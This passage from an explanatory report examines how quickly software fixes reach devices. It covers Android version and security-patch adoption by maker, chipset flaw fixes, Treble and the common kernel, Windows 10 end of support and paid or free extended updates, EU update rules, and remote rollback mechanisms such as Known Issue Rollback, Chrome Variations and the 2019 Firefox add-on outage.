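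Jones and colleagues studied the last step, installation, using records from a social network's app to see when phones changed to a new build of Android. The median change came 11 days after the operator's announcement, and about 70% of the observed changes came within 14 days. This timing probably reflects staged rollouts of around two weeks more than owners' reluctance to update. People opened the app only every six days on average, so some phones had updated a few days before the app recorded it.

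The method makes updating look faster than it was in two ways. Jones and colleagues matched each build change to the latest announcement before it, so a phone that skipped October's update and installed November's counted as prompt. They also left out phones that never changed build. The result is less informative about Samsung than about Google and Motorola, because many Samsung phones kept the same build number until they got a new yearly version.

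### How far each yearly version has spread

Google's count of October 19, 2026 put Android 17 on 1% of active devices, Android 16 on 25.4% and Android 15 on 14.7%, according to Sharma. The table gives the share of devices on each version or a later one. The figures for December 1, 2025 come from heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*.

| Version or later | December 1, 2025 | October 19, 2026 | Rise in points |
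|---|---|---|---|
| Android 17 | not yet released | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Android 16 | 7.5% | 26.4% | 18.9 |
| Android 15 | 26.8% | 41.1% | 14.3 |
| Android 14 | 44.0% | 56.4% | 12.4 |
| Android 13 | 57.9% | 68.2% | 10.3 |
| Android 12 | 69.3% | 77.8% | 8.5 |
| Android 11 | 83.0% | 88.3% | 5.3 |

Android 14 is the only version that passed 50% between the two counts. A straight line between the counts crosses 50% in early May 2026, about 31 months after Google released Android 14 in October 2023. This interval is roughly fifteen times the half-time of iOS 27.

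The neighboring versions give similar results. Android 13, released in August 2022, was already past 50% in December 2025. At the pace in the table, it would have crossed 50% around March 2025, also after about 31 months. If its share rose faster before December, it crossed later, but still within about 39 months of its release. Android 15 was still at 41.1% about two years after its release. A yearly version of Android therefore takes between two and a little over three years to reach half of active devices.

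The version number has also become a less reliable guide to what a phone can do, because Google now adds features several times a year. Android 16 was first released in June 2025, but its redesign arrived in a September update, and another feature release followed in December. Two phones on Android 16 can therefore look and behave differently.

### Updated phones and new phones

An Android version's share rises when owners update their phones or buy new ones. Google's counts don't separate the two, but the counts for older versions give some indication of how much of the rise comes from new phones.

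The share of devices on Android 10 or older fell by close to a third in less than eleven months, from 17.0% at the first count to 11.7% at the second. Google released Android 11 in 2020, and hardly any manufacturer would still have been offering it as an upgrade by 2026, so nearly all of this fall must come from people who stopped using their old phones.

The combined share of Android 11, 12 and 13 fell from 39.0% to 31.9%, a relative drop of 18%. Phone replacement could explain all of that drop too, even if people replaced these phones only a little over half as fast as the oldest ones. So of the 18.9 points that Android 16 and 17 gained, up to 12.4 may come from people replacing old phones. The other 6.5 match the decline of Android 14 and 15, whose users were more likely to have an upgrade available.

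This accounting is rough. One phone's update from Android 13 to 14 could have offset another's update from 14 to 16, leaving Android 14's share unchanged, and some cheap phones are sold with the previous year's version. Growth in the number of active devices would also lower the old versions' shares, even if nobody replaced a device.

Updates matter more in a version's first year. In April 2025, Android 14 was on 27.4% of devices and Android 15 on 4.5%, according to 9to5Google's *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update*. Samsung sent Android 15 to most of its phones just after that count. By December, the share on Android 14 had fallen by 10.2 points, and the share on Android 15 or later had risen by 22.3 points. Phones with Android 14 were still fairly new, so people are unlikely to have discarded more than a third of them in eight months. Updates probably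 caused most of the drop, and Samsung's were likely the largest part.

This makes the counts very sensitive to their dates. Android 15 was on 4.5% of devices in April 2025, just before Samsung's main rollout of that version, and Android 16 was on 7.5% that December, after Samsung's main rollout. The higher share therefore doesn't show that owners had become quicker to update. The 1% for Android 17 is hard to compare with either figure because it was counted on day 125, while the first count for Android 16 came on day 174. Such a small share suggests that few phones other than Google's Pixels had received Android 17 by mid-October.

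### Which makers deliver a new version first

Android 16 reached Google's Pixel phones on June 10, 2025, the day it was released. Samsung began sending it to the Galaxy S25, its most expensive line of ordinary phones, on September 15 and to the previous year's S24 in October, according to the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc. The delay was 97 days for the S25 and about four months for the S24.

Jones and colleagues found much the same difference in 2019. Among phones that got Android 10 that year, about 55% of Google's had it within 20 days of the release, as did about 70% of those from Essential, a small company that made few changes to Google's system. None of the four American operators released Android 10 for any phone until mid-December, more than 100 days after Google did. On Samsung's Galaxy S10 phones at two of the operators, the app first recorded the new version an average of 7.7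 days after the operator released it, so the owners accounted for only a small part of the delay.

Samsung's flagship phones waited about as long for a new Android version in 2025 as in 2019. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2019 date applies to American operators and the 2025 date to the start of Samsung's rollout. In between, Samsung was much slower with Android 15, which most of its phones got only in April 2025.

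By December 1, 2025, Samsung, Oppo, OnePlus and Nothing had upgraded most of their compatible phones and tablets to Android 16, according to heise online. But only 7.5% of active devices ran it. If heise online is right, either the compatible models were a small part of the phones in use, or many of their owners had not installed the update. 9to5Google described the rollout as wide mainly among higher-end devices, which fits the first explanation better. A manufacturer's announcement that it has finished an upgrade can therefore be true even when most of its customers still use an older version.

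### Security patches by maker

Most phones that miss a yearly Android version can still get monthly fixes for the version they have. Acar and colleagues gathered 367,000 update records for 599 devices from 2014 to 2023, including cheap phones that earlier studies left out. They measured the delay between Google's bulletin and the manufacturer's release, so their figures exclude the time owners take to install an update.

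| Maker | Average updates over a model's life | Average days between updates | Average delay after the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel | One for every month of support | About 30 | None |
| Samsung | 16.5 | 50 | 25 to 62 days, depending on schedule |
| Oppo | 8 | 85 | 35 days |
| Xiaomi | 3 | 48 | 32 days |

Google's Pixel phones do best, showing no delay, but this is partly because Acar and colleagues used the date on which Google built the software, and owners received it later. Samsung's overall average of 140 days is misleadingly high because it includes patch levels from 2016 and early 2017, which Samsung assigned to its devices in one batch about 2,000 days late.

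Xiaomi's models received only three updates on average, and the first and last were 170 days apart. Some updates may be missing, because the records come from a third-party archive. Xiaomi's delay was slightly shorter than Oppo's and about the same as Samsung's, and it fell from 163 days for the December 2018 fixes to 25 days in 2023. But a short delay is of little use if a phone gets hardly any updates. One Oppo phone sold in Indonesia got its updates within ten days of the bulletin, but it received only two.

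Samsung updates its phones on different schedules, often depending on price. Expensive models usually start with monthly updates and move to quarterly and then twice-yearly ones as they age, while many cheaper phones start on one of the less frequent schedules. No Samsung tablet was ever on the monthly schedule.

The measured delay runs from a bulletin to the release of an update at that bulletin's patch level, so it understates how long fixes take on the slower schedules. If a phone skipped the previous two monthly bulletins, their fixes arrive in the same update but have waited one and two months longer. The average extra wait across all fixes is half the difference between the update interval and one month. The last column applies this adjustment to Samsung's figures.

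| Samsung's schedule | Average number of updates | Median days between updates | Average delay after the bulletin | Estimated average wait for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 30 | 25 days | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 53 | 42 days | about 53 days |
| Twice a year | 4 | 91 | 62 days | about 92 days |

The same correction applies to the 24 days that Jones and colleagues found in the United States. The average model there received only 35% of the monthly updates, which adds roughly a month to the average wait.

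Update frequency and delay also vary by the country where a phone is sold. Among Samsung phones on the monthly schedule, those sold in Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India received about 38 updates each, roughly 20 days after the bulletin. Those sold in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received 15 to 17 updates over almost the same period, around 50 days after the bulletin. Acar and colleagues don't establish why, but the manufacturer and the schedule were the same, so the cause must lie in the local versions, the local operators or the mix of models people buy in each country.

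### Flaws in the chipset

Fixes for chipset flaws move through the whole chain most slowly. Klischies and colleagues linked 3,676 chipset flaws to 6,866 phone models. Chip makers reuse code from one chip to the next, so a single flaw can affect hundreds of phone models. The median was 652 models for a flaw in a MediaTek chipset and 277 for a flaw in a Qualcomm chipset.

For flaws that phone makers fixed, a quarter of the affected models had an update within 44 days after the chip maker published the flaw, half within 71 days, and 95% within 266 days. In a comparison with other software, the paper instead gives a median of 52 days and doesn't explain the difference. The 71-day figure is probably better because it is reported with the rest of the distribution.

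These are phone models, not individual phones, so a popular Samsung phone and an obscure one that sold a few thousand units count equally. A model counts as soon as its maker offers the update, even if nobody has installed it. If the popular models get their updates first, more than half of the affected phones could have had an update available by day 71.

About 40% of the flaws never appeared in any update's list of changes. The paper is again inconsistent, giving 40.8% in one place and 43% in another. Manufacturers may have fixed some of these flaws without listing them, but neither phone owners nor anyone calculating a half-time can tell. The 71-day figure therefore covers only the flaws whose fixes manufacturers documented.

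The first phone model to get the update for a given flaw typically got it 182 days before the last. The chip maker's patch was the same for all of them, so the gap comes from the phone makers and operators.

### Treble

Google has tried to shorten the chain mainly by separating the parts that different companies maintain. Before 2017, Android's system programs loaded the chip maker's code directly into their own memory and depended on details of a particular kernel. A new version of Android therefore needed new code from the chip maker, even for a chip that the company had stopped selling.

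Project Treble, which Google introduced with Android 8, separated chip-specific code from the rest of the operating system. Yim and colleagues describe how Google put each part in its own image. The two images communicate through versioned interfaces, and manufacturers have to pass automated tests to show that their phones conform to them. A manufacturer can then install a newer system image while keeping the old chip-specific code. Google later built on the same idea to update some system modules itself, without the manufacturer.

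Jones and colleagues found that security updates came out an average of 19 days after the bulletin for Treble phones and 26 days for others. The seven-day gain is modest, and Treble may not have caused all of it. It is unlikely to be explained by Treble phones being newer, because a model's age had almost no effect on the delay in their data. But the two groups may have had different makers and operators, and the median delay for a Motorola phone could differ by 27 days depending on the operator alone. Treble also doesn't help with flaws in the chip maker's own code, which the chip maker still has to patch.

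Treble's main purpose was to make yearly version upgrades easier. At the end of 2019, 52% of the Treble phones in the app's records ran Android 10, while the published totals imply that only about 2% of the other phones did. However, Pixels probably made up more than a quarter of the Treble group, and they get new versions immediately anyway. Even if all of those Pixels had Android 10, about a third of the remaining Treble phones had it too. That is still far above 2%, but most phones without Treble were at least two years old, and many manufacturers had stopped offering new versions for phones that old, with or without Treble.

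Acar and colleagues credit the separation for the long series of updates to Samsung's Galaxy S10 and S20 phones, most of which went through four yearly versions of Android. All of these phones were expensive flagships, which Samsung would have supported best anyway.

Worldwide counts show no improvement since Treble. In July 2017, shortly before its release, 27% of Android devices ran a version that was at least three years old, according to Mahmoudi and Nadi. In October 2026, 43.6% ran Android 13, by then more than four years old, or an older version. People may keep their phones longer now, and there were probably more first-time buyers with new phones in 2017, so Treble could have made each upgrade cheaper even as the share of devices on old versions rose. But that share would probably not have grown this much if Treble had greatly increased the number of phones that get new versions.

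### The common kernel

Google next standardized the kernel. Manufacturers used to ship kernels that they and the chip maker had modified, and they had to merge every Linux fix into each one. Under the newer design, Google builds one core kernel for all manufacturers, who add their hardware drivers as separate modules.

*Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us* (2019) gives a baseline from before this change. It found that kernel fixes appeared in Google's bulletins a mean of 324 days after Linux developers wrote them. Fixes for Qualcomm's components took 307 days. The standard deviation for the Linux fixes was about 310 days, so the delays varied widely and some very old fixes may have raised the mean.

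Shehada and Qian's figure of 21.5 days isn't directly comparable with the older figure of 324 days. Theirs is the median time until a fix reaches Google's kernel code, while the older figure is the mean time until the bulletin. Including unpatched cases also more than triples the newer figure. Google may well have become faster at merging fixes, but these studies can't show by how much.

A merged fix still has to get into the software that a phone downloads. Shehada and Qian followed fixes from Linux to the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 and found a median delay of 181 days across eight combinations of a flaw and a phone. With so small a sample, a few different cases could have changed the median considerably. The median also excludes flaws that Google had not fixed on those phones by the end of the study.

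Even so, six months is a long time for phones whose maker also maintains the common kernel. No other manufacturer had to adapt the fix, so fragmentation between companies can't explain this delay. The delay is consistent with the finding that Pixels get each bulletin's patches promptly, because that finding was measured from the bulletin rather than from the Linux fix. Studies that measure from the bulletin leave out any earlier delay.

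### Longer support promises

In 2023, Google extended the period of security updates for new Pixels from five years to seven, according to *Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024). The longer period can raise the share of phones that eventually get a fix, but it doesn't make any single update arrive sooner. It also can't change adoption figures before late 2028, because a phone released in late 2023 would have received updates until then under the five-year policy.

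Promising updates may do little to speed them up. Phones in Google's earlier Android One program came with nearly unmodified Android and a promise of at least two yearly upgrades and three years of monthly fixes. Jones and colleagues found 1,048 of these phones in the app's records. Those that got Android 10 in 2019 received it an average of 105 days after its release, about as late as Samsung's phones. At the end of the year, 75% of the Android One phones were still on Android 9.

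## End of support: devices that updates no longer reach

Even when a maker provides seven years of updates, support eventually ends, and the maker issues no further updates for that device or version. The device keeps working, and its updater may keep checking the maker's servers without finding anything new.

Different editions of the same product can lose support on different dates. Microsoft ended support for the ordinary editions of Windows 10 on October 14, 2025, but it supports a long-term edition for companies until January 12, 2027, according to Microsoft's *Plan for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 end of support* (2026). An older long-term edition from 2016 lost support on October 13, 2026.

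### Four reasons a fix doesn't arrive

A device can also miss a fix while its maker still issues updates. It may be unable to run the new version, its owner may need to enroll first, or the owner may have turned updates off.

| Situation | Example | Can it still get an urgent fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has stopped issuing updates | A Windows 7 laptop | Only if the maker makes an exception |
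| The hardware can't run the new version | An iPhone XR, which can't go beyond iOS 18 | Yes, if the maker also fixes the old version |
| Updates go only to enrolled devices | A home computer with Windows 10 | Yes, once the owner enrolls |
| The owner has turned updates off | A phone with automatic updates off | Yes, once the owner installs it |

Makers sometimes issue fixes after regular support ends. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014 but issued a fix for it in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm was spreading. In September 2025, Apple fixed a flaw on the iPhone 6s, a 2015 model, because attackers were exploiting it. Large companies that keep their old code and update servers can do this, but a small phone maker that depends on a chip maker for part of the code may not be able to.

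One computer can be in several of these situations. A ten-year-old desktop running Windows 10 may have a processor that Windows 11 doesn't support and an owner who has never enrolled it. Enrolling would get it security fixes but not Windows 11.

### Extended updates for Windows 10

Microsoft still writes security fixes for Windows 10 but gives them only to computers in its Extended Security Updates program. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, a home user's computer must run 22H2, the last version of Windows 10, and the owner must sign in with a Microsoft account. Enrollment is free for people who sync their settings with Microsoft's servers. Others can pay $30 or spend 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points. Holwerda (2025), in *Another win for the Digital Markets Act*, reported that Microsoft dropped the syncing condition in the European Economic Area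 after complaints from consumer groups.

Computers that belong to a company network can't use the consumer program. Companies can buy up to three years of updates instead. The first year cost $61 per computer, and the second costs $122, according to ServerNews' *ESU на носу* (2026).

The consumer program was due to end in October 2026. On June 25, 2026, Microsoft extended it to October 12, 2027, without a press release. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, found the change in a note on an old blog post and an edited support page. Bissett's own site, which tracks such dates, still showed the old date on four pages for another 76 days. Coverage continued automatically for owners who had already enrolled.

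On September 8, 2026, Microsoft released 966 security fixes across its products, including two for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Windows 10 computers got the fixes that applied to them only if they were enrolled. Owners can enroll at any time before the program closes and receive all the fixes issued since support ended, so enrolling late only delays the fixes.

Microsoft also offers unenrolled computers a package that updates the parts of Windows needed for enrollment but contains no security fixes. The company can therefore still produce software for these machines, and withholds the fixes by policy.

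### How many computers still run Windows 10

Statcounter put Windows 10 at 25.2% of Windows desktops in October 2026, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11 legt unaufhaltsam zu* (2026). The share had been 27.8% in September, after falling 2.4 points from August, as reported in WinFuture's *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (2026). Lansweeper's inventories showed a lower share, 16.9%, in July.

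Most of the gap is probably because Lansweeper's figures cover only workplaces, while Statcounter's also include homes. Computer Weekly did report a Lansweeper figure of 23% for "consumers", but this is almost certainly the 22.7% that Libeer gives for companies in the consumer and retail industry.

Households appear to be much further behind. In January 2026, the antivirus company ESET estimated that 49.5% of home computers in Germany ran Windows 11 and most of the rest ran Windows 10, according to Windows Latest (2026). If half of all Windows computers are at work and Lansweeper's share applies to them, about 43% of home computers would have to run Windows 10 to match the overall 30% that Statcounter found in August. That is compatible with ESET's estimate, although Germans have tended to keep Windows 10 longer than people elsewhere.

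The timing also supports this explanation. When support ended in October 2025, Windows 10's share was in the low to mid 40s in Lansweeper's count and just over 40% in Statcounter's, according to SecurityWeek (2025). The two counts diverged only afterward, when companies had to pay for every machine they kept on Windows 10 while households could stay on it for free. Libeer also notes that insurers and security standards penalize unsupported systems.

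Some of the gap is measurement error, however. Statcounter's estimate of Windows 10's share fell by 9.5 points in February 2026, to 26.3%, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*. By August it was back to about 30%. Few people reinstall an old operating system, so at least one of these figures must be several points off.

Other counts also depend heavily on whose computers they include. Action1's *Windows 10 End of Life* reports data from a company that sells update-management software, SecurityWeek cites the antivirus company Kaspersky, and Windows Latest quotes the finance chief of the computer maker HP.

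| Count | Date | Computers covered | Share on Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action1 | October 2025 | Machines managed with its software | 26% |
| Statcounter | October 2025 | Page views | just over 40% |
| Lansweeper | October 2025 | Company inventories | low to mid 40s |
| Kaspersky | October 2025 | Its users | 53% |
| HP | May 2026 | HP's installed base | about 30% |
| Lansweeper | July 2026 | Company inventories | 16.9% |
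| Statcounter | August 2026 | Page views | about 30% |
| Statcounter | October 2026 | Page views | 25.2% |

Kaspersky found that nearly 60% of its corporate users were on Windows 10, a larger share than among its users as a whole. Workplaces therefore don't always leave Windows 10 sooner than other users, and Lansweeper's customers may be better organized than most companies. Microsoft says Windows is on 1.6 billion active PCs. If Statcounter's October share, which is based on page views, also held for devices, about 400 million of those PCs would still run Windows 10.

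### Who has enrolled

Microsoft has not published the number of enrolled computers. The only available figure is 14%, and two sources disagree about what it is a share of. ThreatCluster's *Windows 10 Devices Face Heightened Security Risks with High CVE Count*, an automated news summary, says 14% of Windows 10 devices have the extended updates. Windows Latest interprets it as 14% of all PCs, which would mean more than four fifths of Windows 10 PCs are enrolled, since roughly 17% of all PCs still run Windows 10.

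Libeer's count of known security flaws fits ThreatCluster's version better. In Lansweeper's data, the average Windows 10 device had 1,903 known flaws and the average Windows 11 device had 652. If enrolled Windows 10 computers have about as many flaws as Windows 11 computers, and 14% of the Windows 10 machines were enrolled, the others would need to average about 2,100 flaws each to produce the Windows 10 average. If more than four fifths were enrolled, the others would need to average about 8,000, which is hard to believe. The calculation is crude, because the counts may include flaws in other programs, but it suggests that most of these company computers were not getting fixes. It doesn't cover home computers, for which enrollment can be free.

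Outdated hardware is the reason only a few workplace computers are still on Windows 10. Just 2.8% of the Windows 10 devices in Lansweeper's data fail the requirements for Windows 11. Many of the others probably run equipment such as tills or factory machines, whose makers have approved only Windows 10. According to ServerNews, Lansweeper told The Register that the remaining computers are mostly ones where paying for updates is cheaper or easier than replacing the attached hardware.

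A 2025 analysis by the software company ControlUp found that hardware kept a quarter of consumer PCs from running Windows 11, compared with 13% of company PCs, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*. PIRG, an American consumer group, estimated that about 400 million computers in total can't run Windows 11, Windows Central reported.

### Phones past their last patch

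Nobody publishes a count of Android phones that have had their last security patch, but Google's figures for the share of devices on each Android version allow an estimate. Google stopped issuing security patches for Android 12 in the spring of 2025, and 31.8% of active devices ran that version or an older one in October 2026. Google has usually stopped patching one yearly version each spring. If it stopped patching Android 13 in 2026, the share rises to 43.6%.

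Some phones with old versions of Android could still install a newer one, so they aren't past their last patch, which lowers the estimate. But many phones with Android 14 or later no longer get patches because their makers ended support early, as Xiaomi has often done. If that is true of a tenth of phones with Android 14 or later, it raises the estimate by almost six percentage points. A reasonable central estimate is that about two fifths of active devices are past their last patch, though anything from a third to a half is plausible. This excludes most phones in China.

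The share is lower for iPhones. In Apple's June 2026 count, 79% of all iPhones had iOS 26. Many of the other 21% could run it but had not updated, so 21% is an upper limit on the share that could not. TelemetryDeck found iOS 26 or later on 93% of iPhones and iPads at the end of November, which would lower the limit to 7%, but its sample probably includes few old devices because many apps no longer install on old systems. If about a tenth of iPhones could not run iOS 26, that would fit both counts. The share that can't run iOS 27 is at least as high, because Apple doesn't restore support for models it has dropped.

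An iPhone that can't run the latest system can still get security fixes for years. After iOS 26 dropped support for the iPhone XR and XS, Apple continued to patch iOS 18, the last version those phones can run. An Android phone that can't run the latest version depends on its manufacturer for fixes, and the manufacturer has usually stopped updating that model.

### When the browser stops too

A browser can keep getting updates after support for its operating system ends. Chrome and Edge have their own updaters, so an unenrolled Windows 10 computer still gets new browser versions. Microsoft has promised to update Edge on Windows 10 until at least October 2028, whether or not the owner enrolls.

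Browser makers eventually stop supporting old operating systems because each one needs separate testing and lacks functions that newer code uses. They tend to wait until few users are left or the system's maker has ended even its paid updates. Microsoft's last paid updates for Windows 7 came in January 2023, and Chrome dropped Windows 7 the following month. Computers running Windows 7 stayed on Chrome 109, which gradually became as outdated as the system. Mozilla kept patching an old version of Firefox for these computers.

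Google raised Chrome's minimum Android version to 10 in August 2025. In October 2026, 11.7% of active devices ran Android 10 or older. That figure includes Android 10 devices, which meet the new minimum, so the change cut off a somewhat smaller share. Far more phones have received their last system patch, so most phones with an outdated system can still get a current browser.

Installing a newer Chrome on an old iPhone generally doesn't replace the code that displays web pages. Safari's engine is part of iOS, and in most countries Apple requires every other iPhone browser to use that engine.

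### What the law requires

The EU's ecodesign regulation for phones and tablets, Regulation 2023/1670, sets a minimum period for updates. For units put on the market from June 20, 2025, manufacturers must keep free operating-system updates available for at least five years after they stop putting the model on the market. Someone who buys a phone in its first year on sale may therefore be covered for six or seven years.

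The regulation also requires manufacturers to pass security updates on to users within four months, and updates with new functions within six. Both periods start when the system's developer publishes the source code or, if the code isn't public, when the update appears on other devices. These limits are loose, since even Samsung's slowest schedule delivered updates an average of 62 days after Google's bulletin, well within four months.

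The five-year rule is weakly worded because it applies to manufacturers "if they provide" updates. A manufacturer could argue that the rule lets it provide none, as long as it treats all units of a model the same.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, closes much of that gap for security flaws. It covers most products with digital elements, including computers, operating systems and browsers, and its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must handle security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where it makes sense for the product, security updates must install automatically by default, though users can opt out. Each update must also stay available for at least ten years, so a laptop switched on in 2035 after years of disuse could still install the last one.

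The Act lets a maker limit fixes to the newest version of its software only if users can move to it for free and without paying to change their equipment. For many Windows 10 owners, the move to Windows 11 would have failed the second condition because their computers can't run it. The Act doesn't help them, though, because it generally excludes products that were on the market before December 2027.

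That exclusion covers nearly every device now in use. The ecodesign regulation applies from an earlier date, June 2025, but excludes laptops, desktops, phones with rollable screens and high-security phones. Neither law applies to phones sold only outside the EU. Manufacturers may offer the same updates elsewhere, but Samsung's phones in Honduras got fewer than half as many updates as those on the same schedule in Luxembourg.

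The Cyber Resilience Act also defines the duty in terms of security. An AI model's dangerous advice may not count as a vulnerability if no attacker is involved, and the Act would then not require the maker to send out a correction.

### The ceiling

If two fifths of Android devices have already received their last patch, a fix to the operating system itself can reach at most 60% of Android devices, so there is no point at which it reaches 90%.

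A low ceiling also lengthens the half-time. To reach half of all devices, the fix has to reach five sixths of the 60% that can receive it. If a constant share of the remaining eligible devices updates each day, this takes about 2.6 times as long as reaching half of the eligible devices. An analyst who sees only the total could easily attribute the delay to owners who are slow to update, when it is caused by devices that can't receive the fix.

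A maker can extend support so that updates still reach older devices, as Microsoft did for the Windows 10 computers enrolled in its program. Companies can increase the share of devices that updates can reach by moving many machines to a supported version at once, if the hardware allows it. This is why Windows 10's share in Lansweeper's data fell from over 40% to 16.9% in about nine months. Most old phones get neither extended support nor a move to a supported version, so the number of unsupported phones falls only as people replace them.

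If Android 10 and older versions keep losing share as fast as they did in Google's counts between December 2025 and October 2026, their combined share will halve about every 20 months and take almost six more years to fall below 1%. Meanwhile, newer phones reach the end of support and join the unsupported devices as people discard older ones.

Longer support reduces the number of phones left without updates. In a simple model, sales are constant and the same fraction of phones goes out of use each year. If phones stay in use for L years on average and get updates for s years after sale, the share without updates is exp(−s/L). With an average use of four years, three years of updates leave 47% of phones without updates, five years leave 29% and seven years leave 17%. Real phones rarely go out of use in their first year, so the true shares would probably be lower. A new policy takes years to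 have this effect because it usually doesn't cover phones people already own.

The consumer program for Windows 10 ends on October 12, 2027. Windows 10's share, as measured by Statcounter, fell from just over 40% to 25.2% in the first year after the end of support. If it fell by the same proportion again, it would be about 16% in October 2027. But the decline could slow, because many of the remaining home computers need replacing, and PC sales in the third quarter of 2026 were more than 20% lower than a year earlier, according to WinFuture.

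## Changing software without a new system version

A phone that no longer gets system updates can often still download new settings and replace individual parts of its software. Makers also change software on up-to-date devices this way, because it is usually much faster than delivering a new version of the whole system or browser.

A remote switch is a setting that a device fetches from the maker's server and that turns a feature on or off. A component update replaces one file or module without changing the rest of the software. Suppose a browser's spelling checker starts to mark correct words as wrong. A remote switch can turn the checker off, or return it to an older method if the browser still contains the code for it, but it can't supply a corrected dictionary. A component update can do that once each device downloads the new file.

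### Settings that a server can change

Microsoft can remotely turn off a fix for an ordinary Windows bug, using a feature called Known Issue Rollback. When its programmers write the fix, they keep the old code alongside the new (Vernon, 2021, *Known Issue Rollback*). A setting determines which version Windows runs. If the fix causes trouble, Microsoft changes the setting on its servers. Computers receive the change through Windows Update and run the old code again after the next restart.

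Vernon, who works at Microsoft, describes a case from April 2020 in which a preview update stopped some games from running because the Microsoft Store no longer recognized add-ons players had bought. Microsoft noticed complaints on social media on April 27 and had found the cause by April 29. At 10 p.m. that day it began sending out the setting. After 20 hours 145 million computers had it, and after about three days 236 million. If a constant share of the waiting computers fetched it each hour, about 246 million would eventually have it, half of them within about 16 hours.

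iOS 27 needed nine weeks to get as far. But the setting was not clearly faster than the small Windows patches of 2006, which most computers in Microsoft's logs had apparently installed within a day, although those logs favored computers that update quickly.

Nearly all of the 236 million computers received the setting before the faulty update, so they never ran the bad code and didn't need repair. Only about 170,000 had installed the update by April 29, and those still had to restart. If the fault had gone unnoticed for another month, far more computers would have had to restart.

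Microsoft has told customers that a rollback might take up to 24 hours to reach home computers and company computers that aren't centrally managed, according to a notice copied by the Operational Defect Database. Only about two thirds of computers had the setting after 24 hours, on the curve estimated from the 2020 figures. The 24-hour limit presumably holds for computers that are switched on and connected. The rollback isn't automatic on centrally managed computers. Microsoft's *New resource on Known Issue Rollback (KIR) for Windows update management* (2025) says that administrators have to configure a policy for it.

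Known Issue Rollback doesn't cover security fixes, because restoring the old code would bring the security hole back. In 2021, about 80% of the fixes for recent versions of Windows 10 used the method. To undo the rest, Microsoft has to send a new update.

Google can turn Chrome features on or off remotely through Chrome Variations, a system that exists mainly for experiments. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, the browser checks for new settings when it starts and every 30 minutes after that, and applies them when it next restarts. Google rarely uses the system to turn off a feature in an emergency, but recommends it for that purpose because a new browser version would take much longer to reach billions of users.

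Nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the browser to restart. A switch avoids the average wait of 3.5 days for a weekly release, but someone who restarts Chrome every 14 days still waits about a week on average for the switch to take effect. A browser that has been closed for a month probably has to start twice, once to fetch the settings and once to apply them.

A switch also works only if developers built it in advance. A post to Chromium's developers asks them to put any change that might cause trouble behind a switch wherever practical, since an emergency patch is slow and expensive. The project's guidelines don't require a switch for every change, because Chromium considers that unworkable at its scale. Companies can also weaken the system. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* describes how an administrator can accept only critical changes or block all changes.

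### Replacing one part

Chrome's component updater lets Google change some files, such as data or program libraries, without releasing a new browser version. In the source code published by Chromium (2014), it first checks for new files one minute after the browser starts and then every five hours. Unlike the separate program that updates Chrome itself, it runs inside the browser, so components don't update while the browser is closed.

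Chromium's *Component Updater* requires Chrome to handle a missing component, so Google could presumably delete a faulty one without breaking the browser, even before it had a replacement. Chrome can use a new data file without a restart, as soon as it reads the file, but may keep an old program library in memory until the browser closes.

The table compares the routes with known timings. Firefox's route, which Mozilla built for experiments, is described in Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019).

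| Route | Time until a connected device fetches a change | Restart | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known Issue Rollback | Up to 24 hours | Windows | Withdraw a security fix |
| Chrome Variations | Up to 30 minutes, 15 on average | Browser | Supply new code or data |
| Chrome component updater | Up to 5 hours, 2.5 on average | Depends on the component | Change code outside the components |
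| Firefox experiments channel, 2019 | Up to 6 hours, 3 on average | None for the 2019 fix | Reach users who had turned it off |

On Android phones with Google Play, Google can update several parts of the software without the phone maker. Google Play services, a background app that supplies other apps with functions such as sign-in and location, updates through the Play store without a restart. It still updates on many phones that no longer get system patches, so a fix to it can reach a much larger share of phones than a fix to Android itself.

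Since Android 10, Google has also sent out some parts of the system, such as the code that plays media files, as separate modules. Many load early in startup, so a new version takes effect only after a restart. The factory version stays on the phone, which can return to it if an update goes wrong.

Apple also delivers some data separately from iOS, including voices and dictionaries. These downloads usually need no restart, unlike Apple's background security updates on an iPhone. Neither company seems to have published an adoption curve for any of these routes.

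An accident in March 2021 gives some idea of the speed on Android. WebView, the component that Android apps use to show web pages, made Gmail and many other apps crash repeatedly. 9to5Google reported that the cause was a bug in the technology Chrome and WebView use for remotely set experiments. Google had to release new versions of both programs through Google Play, which took seven hours, according to CTech's *Gmail, Chrome, other Android apps crash, Google fixes problem after seven hours*. Phones then had to install them. Many owners had already removed WebView's updates by hand, which put the phone back on an older version.

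### Firefox add-ons, May 2019

Add-ons are small programs, such as ad blockers, that people install in their browser. Firefox accepts an add-on only if Mozilla has signed it, and it checks the signature with a chain of digital certificates. Nearly all add-ons shared one certificate in that chain. When that certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on Saturday, May 4, 2019, Firefox began to disable the add-ons that relied on it.

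Mozilla knew when its add-on signing certificate would expire. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that a replacement already existed, but that the team responsible for signing believed Firefox ignored expiry dates. Firefox did ignore them for one type of certificate, but not for this one. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, about 40% to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons.

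The failure spread gradually because each browser checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at its own time. About six hours after the certificate expired, Mozilla sent out a change that postponed these checks to limit the damage. A browser that was always open would have fetched the change 6 to 12 hours after the expiry. Even if every such browser had received it, about 38% of those with add-ons would already have lost them and needed a repair.

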